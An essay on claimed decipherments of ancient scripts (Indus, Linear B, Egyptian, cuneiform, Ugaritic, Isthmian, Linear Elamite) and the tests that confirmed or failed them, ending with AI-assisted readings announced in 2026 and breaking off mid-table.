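### Counting the solutions

*Cracking the Indus Script* (Robinson 2015) counts over 100 claimed decipherments of the script since the 1920s. Farmer and colleagues also give over 100, but they include only published claims and start from 1877, when Alexander Cunningham tried to read the first seal.

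Far more solutions are never published. Rajesh Rao, a computer scientist at the University of Washington who studies the script, told BBC News that he gets emails every week from people who say they have solved it and the "case is closed", according to Smithsonian magazine's *Officials Are Offering $1 Million to Anyone Who Can Decode This Ancient Script*. Even one email a week would bring him about as many solutions in two years as the two counts found in a century or more, although some of the emails probably come from the same people.

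Kanjilal (2025), in *Hunting For Keys To Crack Indus Valley Code*, remembers a claimant who was never included in any count, a tall and very polite man with a briefcase who sat at the back of conferences in Delhi about twenty years earlier. He would tell his neighbours, "I have it!", then take out sheaves of paper covered with Indus signs and explain them. He read the fish sign as *meena*, a word for fish, and another sign as a horse. When Kanjilal asked about two more obscure signs, he said that each was a phallic symbol. A solver who can give the same meaning to any difficult sign never has to leave one unexplained.

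Published claims also often avoid difficulty by covering only a sample of the inscriptions. Farmer and colleagues think claimants tend to publish samples because the number of rules they have to invent becomes absurd only when they go on to hundreds of inscriptions. Samples also suit newspapers, which have room for one seal and its translation but not for a table of exceptions.

People who are trying to be careful can also spread errors. After the 1960s many writers repeated that the Indus script used suffixes but neither prefixes nor infixes (elements placed inside a word). That pattern would favour Dravidian, the language family that includes Tamil, and count against Sanskrit and its relatives. Farmer and colleagues re-examined the sign counts that supporters of the Dravidian theory had published and found that signs with a preferred position were just as common at the start and in the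 middle of inscriptions as at the end. Yet Gregory Possehl's 1996 book, which harshly criticised earlier decipherments, had listed the claim about suffixes as common ground for future research.

### The prize and the politics

In January 2025, Tamil Nadu's chief minister, M. K. Stalin, offered a million dollars to whoever deciphers the Indus script "to the satisfaction of archaeological experts". This condition is sensible, since it leaves the decision to someone other than the claimant. But it also creates work for the experts, because the prize encourages thousands of people to send in solutions and offers no reward for spending a week showing that one is wrong.

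The prize may affect the claimants' judgement as well. Plous cites a 1974 study by Joan Sieber in which people became more overconfident when they had more to gain from doing well. ThePrint reported "renewed vigour" in attempts on the script after Stalin's announcement. It is hard to tell how much of this the prize caused, because new computer methods arrived at about the same time.

Stalin announced the prize at a conference on the Indus civilisation, soon after a study compared Indus signs with graffiti on 15,000 potsherds from Tamil Nadu. The study found that nearly 60 per cent of the signs matched and 90 per cent had parallels. It stressed that the comparison covered only shapes, not any language. This caution was right, since de Hevesy had also found many similar shapes in the Indus script and in rongorongo, half a world away.

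The choice of language matters a great deal in Indian politics. If the seals are in an early Dravidian language, the builders of India's first cities spoke a relative of Tamil, and the ancestors of Sanskrit probably came later from Central Asia, as most historical linguists believe. If the seals are in Sanskrit, its speakers could have been in India all along, and Hindu nationalists can claim the Indus cities as the start of their own tradition. The magazine Outlook presented the prize as the next step in Stalin's "war" against Hindu nationalist history-writing. Later in 2025, the national culture ministry held its own conference on the script near Delhi and asked experts to share their research, according to *The lost languages* (Financial Express, 2025).

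Many people therefore already hope that the Indus seals are in Tamil or in Sanskrit, while a Luwian reading of the Phaistos Disc has no audience of that size. Readers with such a hope have little reason to ask how many free choices the decipherer made. Farmer and colleagues think both sides may be wrong to assume a single language, because there is evidence that people in the Indus cities spoke many.

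The stakes have also led to forgery. N. S. Rajaram, who published a Sanskrit reading with Natwar Jha in 2000, presented a seal as showing a horse. The Vedas, the oldest Sanskrit texts, often mention horses, but clear evidence of horses in the Indus cities is scarce, so the seal would have been important. Michael Witzel and Steve Farmer showed that it was a broken seal of a one-horned bull. Critics have been harassed for such work. The National's *Code unknown* describes online abuse and death threats around the Indus question, and quotes one participant who called it "weird territory" that graduate school had not prepared them for.

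Farmer and colleagues once offered a prize of their own, on quite different terms. *$10,000 Prize Announced by Farmer, Sproat, and Witzel* named five discoveries that would count against their theory that the Indus signs are not writing. Because of the history of forgery, a broad consensus of Indus researchers would have to accept the find as genuine. Farmer and colleagues thought such a discovery very unlikely, but they stated publicly, in advance, what would prove them wrong.

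### Who has to check a claim

Mathematics has departments and journals that check announced proofs for mistakes, but decipherment has no equivalent. Perono Cacciafoco writes that it is not a recognised academic discipline, that it belongs partly to linguistics, philology and cryptology, and that universities do not systematically teach it. A department head once introduced him to new students as the man who worked on "weird stuff that even he himself doesn't understand". By his account, managers are happy to support a decipherer who promises to succeed, but no decipherer can promise that.

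A journal editor who receives a decipherment needs referees from several fields, each of whom can judge only part of it. A specialist in medieval Latin may not know how many free choices a cipher allows, and a cryptographer may not notice bad Latin. This helps to explain how Gibbs's and Cheshire's readings of the Voynich manuscript got into respectable journals before medievalists had looked at them. Newspapers eagerly report such claims, but Perono Cacciafoco expects that even a correct decipherment would stay in the news for only 48 hours, far less time than it takes to check one. Claims spread even faster on social media. When a data scientist announced a reading of the Indus script on X on 24 November 2026, it went viral as a preprint that no referee had approved, according to National Geographic's *Can AI Crack the Code to the Indus Script?* (2026).

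Refuting a claim takes much longer than making one. Cheshire worked out his reading in two weeks. Duhoux complains of the time and printed space spent on unconvincing decipherments. He had only four pages to review Faucounau's book in the *American Journal of Archaeology*, so he put his linguistic objections in a second review elsewhere. If Rao spent a working day on each weekly email he receives, he would lose a fifth of his working time.

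After Ventris died in 1956, Chadwick was the best-known living decipherer and the natural person to write to. In one of his last papers, published in 1999, he asked people not to send him their solutions to the Phaistos Disc. The request was reasonable, since the Disc's text is too short to prove any of them. But a letter from Chadwick might have been the only informed criticism available to an amateur, who would otherwise hear mostly from friends and other enthusiasts.

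Duhoux suggests that it may be better to let each claimant enjoy being convinced that their solution is the best. He ends his review with the hopeful thought that every correct decipherment eventually gains recognition, so a decipherer who is right need not fear critics.

### Thompson and Knorozov

The history of Maya writing gives some reason to doubt this optimism. Eric Thompson, an English archaeologist, was the leading authority on the Maya script until his death in 1975. He believed that its signs stood mostly for ideas and words, and that attempts to read them as sounds would fail. He had grounds for this, because he had shown that phonetic readings proposed by several scholars, including the linguist Benjamin Whorf, did not work.

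In 1952 Yuri Knorozov, a young Soviet scholar in Leningrad, proposed that the Maya spelled many words with signs for syllables. He started from a list that Diego de Landa, a Spanish bishop in Yucatán, had made in the sixteenth century by asking a Maya scribe to write the Spanish alphabet. Everyone who had tried to use the list as an alphabet had failed. Knorozov argued that the scribe had heard the names of the letters and written signs for syllables that sounded similar.

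Knorozov could test this against the few surviving Maya books, in which short texts stand above pictures. The word over a picture of a turkey has two signs, and the first is Landa's *cu*. A Maya word for turkey is *cutz*, so the second sign should be *tzu*, with the last vowel silent. The word over a picture of a dog begins with this same sign, followed by the one Landa gives for *l*. Together they make *tzul*, an old Maya word for dog. Because Knorozov had worked out *tzu* from the turkey and had not chosen it to suit the dog, the word over the dog could have proved him wrong. Wason's student needed a test of this kind but did not look for one.

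Thompson attacked the proposal for the rest of his life. Some of his objections were fair, because a number of Knorozov's individual readings were wrong. Others were political, because the Soviet journal had presented the work as a triumph of Marxist method and Thompson treated it as propaganda. Because of his reputation, few Western scholars cared to disagree with him in public, though Michael Coe, who later reviewed Fischer's claims, did. Most specialists accepted the phonetic approach only in the 1970s, more than twenty years after Knorozov's article, and the decipherment then advanced quickly.

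Thompson's mistake is easy to understand given how many proposed decipherments have failed. Someone who had dismissed every reading of the Indus script without opening it would have been right more than a hundred times. The habit does harm only when a correct reading appears, and by then a lifetime of feedback has reinforced it. Thompson had been right about Whorf's readings, and Knorozov's looked similar. But he could have checked Knorozov's example of the turkey and the dog in a few minutes.

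Knorozov did win in the end, as Duhoux can still say, but people know about him because he won. If somebody published a correct reading of some other script in an obscure journal and nobody followed it up, any count of decipherments would now include it among the failures.

Scholars who had underrated Knorozov could not correct that mistake by trusting his next claim. In the 1960s he led a Soviet team that studied the Indus inscriptions by computer and announced that the language was an early form of Dravidian. Farmer and colleagues wrote in 2004 that the Dravidian theory had not yet produced a verifiable reading of a single Indus sign.

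## How successful decipherments were tested

Scholars had to judge Knorozov's theory about the Indus script by the readings it produced, not by his success with Maya writing. They have judged every decipherment they now accept by its readings too. Linear B is the easiest case to follow because Michael Ventris recorded each step as he took it, including his mistakes, and sent the notes to other specialists.

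Many people had failed to decipher Linear B before Ventris, and *The Decipherment of Linear B* (Chadwick, 1970) describes some of their results. F. G. Gordon (not the Cyrus Gordon who read Linear A as Semitic) translated inventories from Knossos as elegiac poems. He held one tablet upside down and mistook a picture of a chariot frame for a vase pouring out liquid. Georgiev translated a phrase on another tablet as "to the great grandmother-eagle". Scholars now read it as "in the month of Karaerios", and no sign has the same value in the two versions. The Swedish archaeologist Axel Persson found a plausible Greek form of "Poseidon" on the rim of a jar, but Ventris later examined the jar and decided that the marks were not writing.

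Arthur Evans wrongly dismissed evidence that his tablets were in Greek because he was sure they could not be. One tablet has two lines of horses' heads, and in each line a smaller head without a mane follows two signs that look like *po* and *lo* in the Cypriot syllabary. The Greek for "foal" is *polos*.

### Word endings without sounds

Between 1943 and her death in 1950, Alice Kober got further than any of them by asking what she could learn about the language without knowing how it sounded, such as whether it had genders.

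The tablets are lists of people, animals and goods, with pictures and numerals. The word before the sum at the foot of a list must mean "total", and Kober showed that it had two forms. Scribes used one for men and some animals, and the other for women, other animals and things such as swords. Specialists refer to the signs by number, and in their numbering the two forms are 05-12 and 05-31. Kober also found words that occur in a short form and in two longer ones, which her successors nicknamed "Kober's triplets". One of them is

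08-73-30-12
08-73-30-41-36
08-73-30-41-57

She took the changes for grammatical endings. *The Decipherment Process*, from the University of Cambridge, explains the implication using the Italian word for "good", which is *buono* in the masculine and *buona* in the feminine. A scribe using a syllabary would write *bu-o-no* and *bu-o-na*. The signs for *no* and *na* look nothing alike, but both syllables begin with *n* because only the vowel of the ending changes. Someone who knew no Italian could still work out that the two signs share a consonant. By the same reasoning, signs 12 and 41 in the triplet share a consonant, as do signs 12 and 31 in the word for "total".

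The inference does not hold for every language. Japanese adds the same few separate particles to every noun, as in *hito-ha* and *hito-no*, and the syllables *ha* and *no* have no sound in common. But the Linear B words fell into several groups with different sets of endings, as Latin nouns do, so Ventris judged that the endings were true inflections.

### How one value fixes others

Ventris extended Kober's method in 1951, after Emmett Bennett published the tablets from Pylos, on the Greek mainland, with a reliable list of the distinct signs. Ventris described his progress in twenty Work Notes, totaling 176 pages, which he paid to have copied and posted.

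He noticed that signs 08 and 38 nearly always came at the start of a word, and took both to be vowels. The script's other signs each stand for a consonant and a vowel together, so scribes needed a plain vowel sign mainly when a word began with a vowel. Scribes' corrections also helped. One scribe had begun a person's name with 38 and changed it to 28, which suggested that the two signs sounded alike.

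Ventris used grammatical gender to find signs that shared a vowel. The Latin masculines *dominus*, *bonus* and *servus* all end in *-us* and their feminines in *-a*. If Linear B words behaved in this way, the last signs of the masculines would share one vowel and the last signs of the feminines another. He could then fill in a larger version of Kober's grid of consonant rows and vowel columns without knowing what any of the consonants or vowels were. By February 1952 the grid had 48 signs, and Nash (2024), in *Cracking the Code of Linear B*, counts only seven as wrong.

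On 1 June 1952 Ventris guessed that sign 08, the most common sign at the start of words, was *a*. He also guessed that 06 was *na* and 37 was *ti*, because they looked like the Cypriot signs for those syllables. Sign 30 was in the same row as 06 and the same column as 37, so it had to be *ni*.

He then looked for Amnisos, the harbour of Knossos, which Homer mentions. A script without a sign for a bare *m* would have to spell the name something like *a-mi-ni-so*. Only one suitable word on the tablets, 08-73-30-12, began with 08 and had 30 in third place. It was the short form in the triplet above, and 73 was already in the *i* column, as the spelling required. If the word was Amnisos, 73 was *mi* and 12 was *so*. The table shows part of the grid, with the source of each value.

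| Consonant | Vowel *i* | Vowel *o* | Vowel *a* |
|---|---|---|---|
| *t* | 37 = *ti* (guess) | 05 = *to* (grid) | |
| *s* | 41 = *si* (grid) | 12 = *so* (Amnisos) | 31 = *sa* (grid) |
| *n* | 30 = *ni* (grid) | 52 = *no* (grid) | 06 = *na* (guess) |
| *m* | 73 = *mi* (Amnisos) | 15 = *mo* (grid) | 80 = *ma* (grid) |
| *k* | | 70 = *ko* (Knossos) | |

The two values from Amnisos determined the values of six other signs: 05, 41, 31, 52, 15 and 80. Ventris could not choose these values, so any word containing one of the six signs could show that he was wrong.

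Another common word, 70-52-12, now read *?o-no-so*, which had to be Knossos. The longer forms in the triplet read as *a-mi-ni-si-* plus one more sign. These fitted the Greek adjectives *Amnisios* and *Amnisia*, "of Amnisos", if the scribes left out a final *s*. The best check was the word for "total", which had not been used to work out the values of any of its signs. Its two forms now read *to-so* and *to-sa*, and Greek has *tossos* and *tossa*, "so much". Kober had known the word's meaning from the arithmetic and the difference in gender from the pictures.

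Reading the script as Greek also led Ventris to correct the grid. He recognised the words for "boy" and "girl" as *ko-wo* and *ko-wa*, early forms of the Greek *koros* and *kore*. This put sign 42 in the *o* column, where he had placed sign 10. Sign 10 then became *u*, and a set of endings he had charted the year before now matched those of Greek nouns in *-eus*, such as the word for "king". In November 1951, while still looking for Etruscan, he had remarked that *-eus* was an "almost perfect equivalent" of what sign 10 did.

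Ventris had not been looking for Greek. As late as 20 March 1952 he filled much of a Work Note with Etruscan parallels, and an Etruscan ending had strengthened his belief that one row of the grid began with *n*. Nash points out that a correct guess worked in the grid even if the reason for it was wrong. Ventris called the Note of 1 June "a frivolous digression" and expected the Greek idea to "dissipate itself in absurdities". He listed evidence against it, including the sign for "and" at the end of words, which did not seem to match the Greek *te*. The sign turned out to be *qe*, an older form of *te* that is close to the Latin *-que*.

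Palaima warns that Chadwick's account, written while classicists were attacking the decipherment of Linear B, makes the decipherment's success seem inevitable. He thinks Ventris relied more on intuition than on analytical genius, and that his real strength was his willingness to keep testing the material even if the results contradicted his theory.

### Other readers and a tablet he had never seen

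Ventris announced the reading on BBC radio on 1 July 1952. Chadwick, a specialist in Greek dialects, listened with low expectations because he had heard such announcements before. He copied the latest grid and worked through the texts. After four days he had found 23 plausible Greek words, some of which Ventris had not noticed, and had reached some of the same new sign values as Ventris. Ventris wrote back that a court might suppose he had "pre-cooked the material" to make their results coincide. He was still unsure, and told Chadwick on 28 July that every other day he almost wished the theory were someone else's.

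Carl Blegen's team was digging at Pylos again at about the time of the June Note. *PY Ta 641*, an account of that season's most famous tablet, dates the discovery of the tablet's two pieces to 4 and 10 June 1952, three and nine days after the Note. Nobody studied the tablet until it had been cleaned over the winter. In May 1953 Blegen wrote to Ventris that he had tried the sign values on it, and asked, "Is coincidence excluded?"

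The tablet, Ta 641, is an inventory of vessels with a drawing of each kind. The words for the vessels vary with the legs and handles shown in the drawings. Greeks called the handles of a pot its "ears", and *-o-we* is the Greek for "-eared".

| Words on the tablet | Meaning in Greek | Drawing and number |
|---|---|---|
| *ti-ri-po-de* | two tripods | three-legged cauldron, 2 |
| *qe-to-ro-we* | four-eared | pot with four handles, 1 |
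| *ti-ri-o-we-e* | three-eared, for a pair | pot with three handles, 2 |
| *ti-ri-jo-we* | three-eared | pot with three handles, 1 |
| *a-no-we* | without ears | pot with no handles, 1 |

The tablet was held-out text, meaning it played no part in building the decipherment. Blegen, not Ventris, applied the values, and the drawings showed what the words should mean. Chadwick called the odds against an accident "astronomical" without calculating them, but Ventris and Chadwick's first article, which gave values for 65 signs, allows a rough estimate. If those values were wrong, and so effectively random, the five signs that begin the words for "three" and "four" would come out as *ti*, *ri*, *qe*, *to* and *ro* about once in a billion times. Even if a thousand other combinations would have looked like Greek numbers to a hopeful reader, the chance would be about one in a million.

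The tablet also had its difficulties. No Greek word obviously matches *qe-to*, the name of three narrow-necked jars. Scholars still dispute the descriptions of the tripods, though one seems to have had its legs burnt off. One entry uses the word form for two vessels beside the number 1. Chadwick attributed this to a mistake by the scribe, whose next entry is a pair. He needed this explanation only once, and it would have been worthless if he had needed it for every line.

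The tablet convinced Bennett, who had wavered since the summer of 1952. Two years later Chadwick found a similar case in the museum at Heraklion, among fragments that the weather had damaged during the war. One fragment had half a horse's head on it and fitted the tablet on which Evans had rejected the word for "foal". It supplied the first word of each line, and these words read *i-qo*, "horses", and *o-no*, "asses". The join weakened the doubts that Nicolas Platon, the museum's director, had expressed in a published review. Critics correctly pointed out that the asses on the tablet look just like the horses, which weakens the match a little.

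### What the critics had right

The most determined critic was Arthur Beattie, professor of Greek at Edinburgh and one of Chadwick's former teachers. In *Mr. Ventris' Decipherment of the Minoan Linear B Script* (1956), he attacked the method, the spelling rules and the readings. The article went to press as news came of Ventris's death.

The spelling rules were easy to attack. Scribes dropped many consonants and wrote *l* and *r* alike, so *pa-te* could be *pater*, "father", and *ka-ko* could be *khalkos*, "bronze". By the critics' count, a sign such as *ka* could stand for 70 syllables, so a word of three such signs would have 343,000 possible readings. Chadwick replied that the choices limit one another and that most of the resulting strings are not Greek words. His reply is correct but incomplete, since Young's parlour game showed how easily a player can match short words taken one at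 a time. The pictures and numerals on the tablets answered the objection better, because a reader of tablet Ta 641 has to find a word for a pot with three handles, not just any Greek word.

Beattie also suspected that the argument was circular. If Ventris had used the words he cited to fix the signs' values, it was no surprise that they came out as Greek. Chadwick answered with a puzzle in English. Suppose a message in an unknown script contains the words XYZ, ZYX, XY, ZY, XYYZ and YZZ. Someone who guesses that XYZ is *god* must read the others as *dog*, *go*, *do*, *good* and *odd*. A wrong guess would turn the other five into nonsense. It doesn't matter that *god* was a guess, because the other words test it.

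Chadwick could do the same with the tablets. The words *to-sa pa-ka-na*, "so many swords", stand beside a picture of a sword. Even if somebody had assumed that reading to get the values *to*, *sa*, *pa*, *ka* and *na*, the same signs would still have had to make sense in other words, and they gave the Greek name Xanthos, the word for "all" and most of the town name Phaistos.

Ventris had argued in a similar way from a word of eight signs, *e-te-wo-ke-re-we-i-jo*, which is Greek for "son of Eteocles". He reckoned that eight signs could combine in 200 billion ways. Beattie retorted that with so many variations "anything may happen". But the more strings are possible, the less likely it is that one particular string will be good Greek by accident, unless the reader tries a great many of them. Ventris said he had settled the values and the spelling beforehand.

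Beattie had a better point about a list of spices. He counted three names, a third of the list, with a wrong syllable. For example, the scribe wrote *ka-da-mi-ta* where the Greek *kalaminthe* should give *ka-ra-mi-ta*. Beattie thought these errors discredited the other readings. But the other two-thirds of the names are hard to explain if the sound values are wrong, and people often change the names of plants as they pass them on.

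The Berlin scholar Ernst Grumach asked whether the spelling rules turned foreign words into Greek ones. Chadwick listed words written beside recognisable pictures, among them tripods, swords, horses and two-handled jars, and nearly all the words matched the Greek names for the objects. The grammar matched too. Philologists had worked out from related languages that the Greek for "bigger" once had a plural *-oes*, which no known text contained, and the tablets have *me-zo-e*. They had also predicted an *n-w* in *heneka*, "on account of", but the tablets have *e-ne-ka* without it. This mismatch is evidence that the readings were not adjusted to fit the textbooks.

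Few others shared Beattie's difficulty in accepting Ventris's decipherment. Georgiev and Ernst Sittig had both published their own readings, but gave them up for Ventris's. Sittig had been certain of fourteen sign values, of which three were right. Thompson (2019), in *The Ventris–Chadwick Correspondence and the Decipherment of Linear B*, reports that Beattie never accepted the decipherment. Thompson's bibliography includes a 1959 newspaper article in which Beattie compared it to the Piltdown hoax, in which the remains of an early human were forged. It also includes a correction that Blegen published that year.

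Parts of Linear B are still uncertain. Chadwick estimated that at least 65 per cent of the words are names, and a name can fit several Greek forms with nothing on the tablet to show which is right. Ephron, in a paper read in 1958, pointed out that solving an English cipher removes all coincidences, while a correct reading of the tablets leaves many. More than a dozen rare signs, the subject of Judson's *The Undeciphered Signs of Linear B*, still have no agreed value. These uncertainties don't threaten the rest of the decipherment, because the vocabulary that Ventris and Chadwick published in 1956 had 630 words apart from names, and in a great many of them each sign recurs in other words.

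### Champollion's names and the Canopus Decree

Even with a bilingual text, Jean-François Champollion needed to test his readings. He had the cartouche of Ptolemy from the Rosetta Stone and another that should be Cleopatra's from an obelisk from Philae, whose base has a Greek inscription. If the signs stood for sounds, the two names should share the signs for *p*, *o* and *l*. They did, each in its proper place, and the sign for *l* was the lion that Kircher had taken for a divine being. The sign for *t* differed between the names, which was evidence against his readings unless Egyptian had more than one sign for that sound. Other Greek and Roman names showed that it did.

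In September 1822 Champollion found evidence that Egyptians had used signs for sounds in their own names, not only in foreign ones. He was studying a cartouche from Abu Simbel, a temple built long before any Greek ruled Egypt. It had a sun, an unknown sign and two signs for *s*. The Coptic for "sun" is *re*, so he thought of Ramesses. In another cartouche the same unknown sign followed the ibis of the god Thoth, which suggested Thutmose. The Coptic word for "give birth", *mise*, also suited the unknown sign, which occurs on the Rosetta Stone where the Greek mentions a birthday. Coptic was a useful check because Egyptians had preserved it in church for reasons unrelated to hieroglyphs.

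Some educated people still doubted Champollion's decipherment after he died in 1832. In 1862 the British politician and classical scholar George Cornewall Lewis still denied that anyone could read hieroglyphs. Four years later the German Egyptologist Karl Richard Lepsius found a stone at Tanis, in the Nile Delta, inscribed with a decree that priests had passed at Canopus in 238 BC. Like the Rosetta Stone, it was bilingual, but its hieroglyphic text was complete, while much of the Rosetta Stone's is missing.

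The Canopus Decree was a good test because its contents are specific. It adds a day to the calendar every fourth year and establishes honours for a princess who had died young. A method as loose as Kircher's would not have produced the extra day. Lepsius found that the Egyptian agreed with the Greek when he read it by the established rules. He had the Greek in front of him, so this was not a blind test, but Champollion's grammar had been in print for thirty years and anyone could check that Lepsius followed it. Lepsius had also corrected Champollion's system by showing in 1837 that many signs stand for two or three consonants rather than one. For example, Champollion had read the unknown sign in "Ramesses" as *m*, but it is *ms*.

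### Four sealed translations

Outsiders suspected that translators of Babylonian and Assyrian cuneiform were making up their readings, because one sign could have several sounds and could also stand for a whole word. The decipherment of Linear B later met the same complaint. In 1857 the photography pioneer William Henry Fox Talbot sent the Royal Asiatic Society in London a sealed translation of a long inscription of the Assyrian king Tiglath-Pileser I and proposed that the Society compare it with other scholars' versions. Henry Rawlinson, Edward Hincks and Jules Oppert agreed to take part, and a committee that included the historian George Grote opened the packets in May.

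The four translations gave the same account. In one passage, all four describe the king marching against and conquering a land that had withheld tribute due to the god Ashur, though they spell its name Comukha, Kummikhi, Cummukh and Dummukh. The committee found that Rawlinson and Hincks agreed most closely and that the numbers matched throughout. Talbot, the least experienced, made more mistakes. Oppert's version differed most; he had worked from his own copy and was writing in English, which was not his native language. Where the translations differed widely, the translators had often already marked the passage as doubtful.

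That last finding is as important as the agreement, because translators who were inventing their texts would have had no reason to be unsure at the same points.

The test could not rule out a shared error, because the four men had read one another's publications, and people following the same wrong table would also have agreed. Separate evidence from the inscription of King Darius at Behistun in Iran made a shared error unlikely, because the inscription has the same text in Babylonian and in Old Persian, a language scholars could already read. The sealed packets showed that different people could apply the rules of cuneiform and get the same result, while Behistun showed that the rules were correct.

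### Three alphabets from Ugarit

In 1929 French archaeologists digging at Ras Shamra, the ancient port of Ugarit in Syria, found clay tablets in an unknown wedge-shaped script. Charles Virolleaud published copies of them within about a year, whereas most of Evans's tablets were still unpublished when he died, four decades after he found them. Virolleaud's copies let anyone work on the script, and three people deciphered it in 1930.

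The Ugaritic script had only about thirty signs, so it was an alphabet, and it marked the ends of words. Virolleaud noticed that several bronze axes carried the same group of six signs, and that one axe had a four-sign word before them. A tablet began with a single sign followed by the same six, and he took the single sign to mean "to". In a Semitic language, that sign would be *l*. Hans Bauer, a German specialist in those languages, guessed that the four-sign word meant "axe" and read it as *grzn*, like the Hebrew *garzen*. The word did mean "axe", but it was *ḫrṣn*, so he had two letters wrong.

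Édouard Dhorme, a French scholar in Jerusalem, was working on the same texts. Bauer's first results let him confirm some values, correct others and improve his own, and Bauer accepted many of his corrections by October. That month Virolleaud presented an alphabet he had worked out separately, using longer tablets from the new season's digging, and it was nearly the same as Bauer's and Dhorme's.

Two people who each assigned thirty letters to thirty signs at random would agree on one sign, on average. The early overlap between Bauer and Dhorme was far larger than that, and far larger than the 9 per cent overlap between the keys that Raghavendra's program found for its invented seals. After June the three alphabets are no longer fully independent evidence, because two of the men were reading each other's work. All three men had also assumed from the start that the language was Semitic.

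A school tablet excavated in the 1950s resolved both doubts. A scribe had written the letters of the Ugaritic alphabet on it in order, with a Babylonian syllable sign beside each. Scholars could read Babylonian, so the tablet gave them sound values recorded by someone who had used the script, and these matched the values they had worked out.

### A stela and a mask from Mexico

A reading can also pass one test of this kind and then fail another. In 1986 a large carved stone turned up in a river at La Mojarra, in the Mexican state of Veracruz, with a text of about 500 signs and two dates in the second century AD. The script, called Isthmian or Epi-Olmec, survives in only about a dozen texts. John Justeson and Terrence Kaufman published a decipherment in *Science* in 1993. In their reading, the language is an early relative of the Zoquean languages of southern Mexico, and the text tells the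 story of a warrior king called Harvester Mountain Lord.

A worn column of signs was then found on the side of the same stone, and in 1997 they reported, again in *Science*, that it made sense with their existing sign values. They had not used the column to work out those values, but they read it themselves. They knew what the rest of the stone was supposed to be about, and they could decide how to resolve each unclear sign.

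Stephen Houston and Michael Coe, the Maya specialist who had doubted Fischer's claims, tried Justeson and Kaufman's values on a text that was unknown at the time of their decipherment. It was on the inside of a stone mask in a private collection. The values gave no coherent sense, and in their 2003 paper, *Has Isthmian Writing Been Deciphered?*, Houston and Coe concluded that it had not been.

Justeson and Kaufman did not withdraw the reading. Their main answer to doubters is still the column on the stone, together with their argument that the endings follow Zoquean grammar too regularly for chance. A defender could also reasonably object that Houston and Coe are not specialists in Zoquean, and that a dealer's mask of unknown origin is weak evidence because it could be a fake. But a decipherment should let other competent people read a new text, and so far only Justeson and Kaufman have managed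 that with theirs. Another text as long as the one from La Mojarra, found in a recorded excavation, would probably settle the matter.

### Linear Elamite, still under test

Scribes in Elam, in what is now south-western Iran, wrote in Linear Elamite more than four thousand years ago. In 2022 the French archaeologist François Desset and four colleagues announced that they had found the sounds of all its signs. *Decoding the lost scripts of the ancient world* (Hammer, 2025) covers the work and the dispute about it.

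A shortage of text had held scholars back, as they had only about 40 inscriptions. One of them, a stone from Susa, also has an inscription in Akkadian, and in 1905 the German scholar Ferdinand Bork used the names in it to find seven sign values. Progress then stopped for a century. In 2015 Desset gained access to ten silver vessels and fragments in a private collection in London, with 759 signs on them. In 2017 he noticed a recurring group of four signs. Bork had identified the first as *shi*, and the last two were identical. That pattern fitted the name of King Shilhaha, whom scholars knew from cuneiform texts. Another group had Bork's *r* where the name of Eparti, probably the king's father, required it. Within 15 minutes Desset had five new values, which led him to other names.

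Champollion used this method, and the position of the *r* was a small but real test. Desset can now sound out 1,810 of the 1,863 signs in the corpus, and the rest are too worn to read. But he understands only a few words, because Elamite has no known relatives. A fluent Greek sentence could show that Ventris was right, but for most of Linear Elamite, nobody can tell whether a string of syllables is a sentence.

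Jacob Dahl, an Oxford specialist in ancient Mesopotamia and Iran, rejects Desset's conclusion that every sign stands for a sound. He suspects some are logograms, and he called much of the work "complete rubbish". Desset had expected logograms too, but changed his mind when he could not find any. If Dahl is right, some of Desset's sound values must be wrong, though not necessarily those in the royal names.

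The vessels are a further difficulty because they carry about 41 per cent of all the signs in the corpus, and the family that owns them has no documents to show where they came from. A metallurgist in Italy tested them and found a mixture of silver and copper consistent with the period. Desset argues that no forger could have strung together so many signs into coherent text. This argument is strong for the names, since a forger working before 2017 could not have known how to spell Shilhaha, but weaker for the rest of the text, where the coherence depends on the sign values that Desset is defending.

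Robinson prefers to speak of degrees of decipherment. He notes that specialists can read up to 85 per cent of Maya inscriptions, yet many individual signs are still disputed. At the end of 2025, scholars of Linear Elamite had a promising set of names, a full table of proposed sounds and meanings for very few words. An inscription from a recorded excavation, preferably with an Akkadian version, would be the best test of the table.

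### Safeguards and false starts

The table sets the safeguards against the cases.

| Script | Text that played no part in the reading | Other people who applied it | Check from outside the script |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear B | Ta 641 (1953); the joined horse tablet (1955) | Chadwick, Blegen, then scholars in many countries | Pictures, numerals, place names |
| Egyptian | Canopus Decree (1866) | Lepsius and later Egyptologists | Greek versions; Coptic |
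| Babylonian and Assyrian cuneiform | The 1857 inscription, in part, as some of the translators had seen it | Four translators with sealed versions | Old Persian version at Behistun |
| Ugaritic | Tablets from 1930; school tablet from the 1950s | Three scholars, partly independent | Inscribed axes; Babylonian sound list |
| Isthmian | Side column (1997), with sense; mask (2003), without | Houston and Coe, who failed | Dates; otherwise none |
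| Linear Elamite | Still needed | Disputed | Kings' names in cuneiform |

None of these safeguards required a decipherer to begin with a sound theory, and most successful decipherers did not. Champollion wrote in 1821 that hieroglyphs were signs of things and not of sounds, a year before he showed the opposite. As a schoolboy, Ventris told Evans that the language of the tablets was probably Sumerian, and he then believed for twelve years that it was related to Etruscan. When he sent specialists a questionnaire asking for their views in 1950, hardly anyone seriously considered Greek. Kober, who did not think guessing at the language was useful, replied that the questionnaire was a waste of time.

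## Decipherments announced with AI in 2026

Two decipherments that made news in 2026 have yet to pass tests like those that Linear B passed. In June Tom Di Mino read Linear A as Semitic, and in November Siva Raj and a collaborator read the Indus seals as Old Tamil. Di Mino and Raj both used Claude, an AI model from Anthropic. Di Mino made the main guess himself and used Claude to search the texts, while Raj had Claude judge what the signs depicted and which language fitted them.

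### A verb in a Minoan prayer

Di Mino is a self-taught AI engineer and amateur linguist from New York's Hudson Valley. According to AI Clambake, whose author knows him socially, he started on Linear A in January 2026 and had his main idea on 22 May. He was studying a formula that Minoan worshippers inscribed at sanctuaries. One example, from Mount Iouktas near Knossos, begins with the word A-TA-I-301-WA-JA. The J is a *y* sound, and 301 is the catalogue number of a sign whose sound is unknown because Linear B does not have it. Forms of the same word occur at five sanctuaries.

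Di Mino guessed that 301 was *na*. The word then ends in *na-wa-ya*, with the consonants *n-w-y*. As a Semitic root, these have to do with dwelling, as in the Hebrew *naveh*, "dwelling place". He went on to read the whole formula as a prayer much like later Hebrew ones, except that it addresses a goddess. He concluded that the language was an ancestor of biblical Hebrew, as Latin is of Italian. (Gordon's Semitic reading of 1957 had started from the names of pots.)

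Many other consonants would also have worked. Biblical Hebrew has at least a dozen verbs whose second and third root consonants are *w* and *y*, though Hebrew normally spells the final *y* as *h*. The table lists some whose meanings would fit a sanctuary.

| If sign 301 were | Root | Meaning in Hebrew |
|---|---|---|
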